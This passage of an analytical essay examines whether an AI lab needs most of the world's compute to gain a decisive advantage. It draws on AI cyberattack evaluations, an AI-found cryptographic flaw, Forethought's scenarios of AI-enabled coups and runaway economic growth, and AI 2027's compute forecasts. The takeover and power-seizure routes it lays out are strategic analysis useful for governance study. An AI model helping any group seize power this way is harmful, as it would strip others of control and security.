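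A rival would gain nothing by running a million copies of the older model if it could never succeed, but a small number of failures can't establish that. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Even if the older model failed all 12 of its own runs, its success rate could still be as high as about 22%. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts.

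More attempts can make up for lower quality only if failing doesn't make the next attempt harder. That is often true of a mathematical problem, but much less true of an attack that alerts the defenders when it fails, so the quality of attempts matters more to an attacker than their number.

### Cheap results from expensive models

Some recent results suggest that a decisive act might take very little compute. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the network was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

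In July 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result in cryptography. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK that experts had missed in two years of examining the scheme. HAWK is a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. The model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute and infrastructure every 80 seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

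Once a lab has a model this capable, its share of the world's chips hardly limits how often it can get such results. But these prices leave out the cost of discovering the methods and training the model, and a lab with too few chips to do that work can't get the same results for $168. Compute share may therefore limit which labs can perform a decisive act, but not what a lab can do once it has the right model.

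The results also fall far short of domination. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network. AISI has said that its simulated networks generally lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. A test like this can't show whether a security team would have noticed the model, locked it out or repaired the damage. It also can't show whether a model could keep control for weeks, succeed against many organisations at once, or use control of computers to gain control of anything physical.

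HAWK had also never been deployed, which made it an easier target than a scheme in use. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the weakness. A leader that kept a similar discovery secret could do more harm, but only to systems that relied on the weak scheme. Defenders also respond to public results. Constantin reports that after AISI's test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

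A decisive attack would have to work against many defended targets and keep working while their owners changed their defences. That would cost far more than $168 and would restore some of the advantage of greater numbers. Nobody has published a test that measures how much of that advantage would return.

### Gaining chips after the lead

Even if a leader needs a dominant share of compute, it doesn't have to start with one. A lab with 15% of the world's compute would need algorithms 5.7 times as efficient as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. If it formed an alliance with a lab that had 10%, and shared its methods, the pair would need algorithms only three times as efficient.

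In its report on coups, Forethought also describes how a leader could extend a temporary advantage by buying chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their projects. If a government centralised AI development in one project, Forethought thinks that project might keep its lead for many years.

Most of these routes require cooperation from investors, suppliers, an ally or a government, and each could demand some control in return. If a state gave a lab most of the country's chips, the state might hold the decisive advantage while the lab worked for it. Sabotage and seizure require no consent, but they would give other chip owners a common enemy.

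A coup could remove the need for consent. Forethought argues that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power in a state with only a fraction of its military forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. If armies come to rely on autonomous systems, a few people might control that fraction without the support of human soldiers. Leaders who took over the country with the most advanced AI could then use its chips, army and industry to seek power over the rest of the world. They might start by controlling a single lab whose share of compute was far from dominant.

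For this route, the lab's share of compute matters less than who supplies the military's AI, whom that AI obeys and how well others can inspect it. Forethought considers the risk serious even with several equally capable AI companies, but higher with only one at the frontier. Compute share therefore matters indirectly, by affecting how many other labs can build comparable systems and inspect the leader's.

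### From chips to factories

A leader might also gain a decisive advantage without violence by outgrowing everyone else economically. In its essay on the subject, Forethought supposes that advanced AI lets a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so that larger economies grow faster. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which arrives sooner for a larger economy. No real economy could reach that point, but the equation shows how a lead might grow. If one economy starts with 60% of the world's output and another with 40%, the larger has 86% of the total when it is nine tenths of the way to its infinite date.

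Under the same equation, a small leader can lose ground to other countries that trade with one another, because Forethought argues that a trading bloc grows like one large economy. If the leader starts with 15% of output and the others form a bloc with 85%, the leader's share falls to 2% when the bloc is nine tenths of the way to its own date. Better technology could outweigh this, but with equal technology an economy must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

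The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar change would raise America's to about 70%. It is mainly unsure whether the leader could stop technology from spreading. For example, American AI systems might earn the most by directing workers in German factories, which would leave many of the resulting robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread.

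A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was more confident. The commenter expected automated research to make leaks rare, and argued that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But a rival with ten times the chips might soon make the same discoveries itself.

Forethought thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, but that this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by using a temporary lead to buy most of the world's compute. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its number of machines every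 month.

Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AI matched human abilities, which would be much too slow. It later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion had already happened. Suppliers might still delay the company or take much of the profit. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could wait a few months and make a deal with a lagging competitor instead.

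### What the scenarios assume

None of these scenarios gives a single lab a majority of the world's compute at the start. AI 2027 comes closest to a forecast for one lab. It assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead and that its share grows from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, when China's AI developers have 12%. This projection may have been slightly too low, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025.

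With that 20%, AI 2027's leader reaches superintelligence and progresses 2,000 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. It uses 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for training and 22% for generating training data. The 6% it uses to run AI researchers supports about 600,000 copies in the forecast's detailed table, although the summary gives about a million. This division of compute is the forecast's best guess. The leader gets this far with a fifth of the world's chips because its algorithms improve extremely quickly, which is the assumption that sceptics dispute.

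Anthropic's paper compares countries instead of labs. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington further restricted Chinese access, and describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Anthropic calls better algorithms a multiplier of compute, "not a substitute for it," because a developer needs compute to discover them. The scenario doesn't amount to a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, and Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line.

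America's large advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of months. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models. The longer lead Anthropic imagines therefore depends on closing these routes, and more chips alone would not produce it. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

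### If the leader had half the share

The table halves the leader's share to show which of these conclusions depend on how many chips the leader has. For Forethought's essay on economic growth, the table halves the country's share of output and the company's share of compute.

| Scenario | Leader's assumed position | With half as much | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 20% of the world's compute | 10% | The leader has fewer chips than China's AI developers instead of 1.7 times as many |
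| Anthropic, United States and China | 11 times China's compute | 5.5 times | The United States still has 85% of the two countries' compute |
| Forethought, one country | About 70% of world output | 35% | The country can no longer outgrow the rest without allies |
| Forethought, one company | Most of the world's compute | Less than half | The company probably loses its monopoly on frontier AI |
| Forethought, coups | No share specified | – | The risk changes little if the military already uses the lab's systems |

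The smaller share would hardly slow AI 2027's leader in absolute terms. The leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, so half of it equals what the leader had seven months earlier. The smaller share would have a larger effect on the leader's position relative to its rivals, because a Chinese project that stole its methods could run them on more chips than the leader had. In the original forecast, the leader would still have more chips after such a theft.

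In Forethought's scenario, the company's success depends much more on its share of compute than on its initial wealth. If it started with $500 billion of physical capital instead of $1 trillion, it would need one more doubling within the same nine months, so its machines would have to double every 27 days instead of every 30. Losing its monopoly would matter more, because another lab could sell AI labour to everyone the company was trying to outgrow.

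A lab that has to match everyone else's combined effective compute needs a longer lead if it has a smaller share of the world's computing power. Halving its share from 15% to 7.5% means its algorithms must be 12.3 times as efficient as everyone else's, up from 5.7 times. Reaching that level takes about four more months of lead if its algorithms improve tenfold a year, and more than eight if they improve threefold. A lab that needs only one model nobody else has could succeed with either share if it had enough chips to develop that model first.
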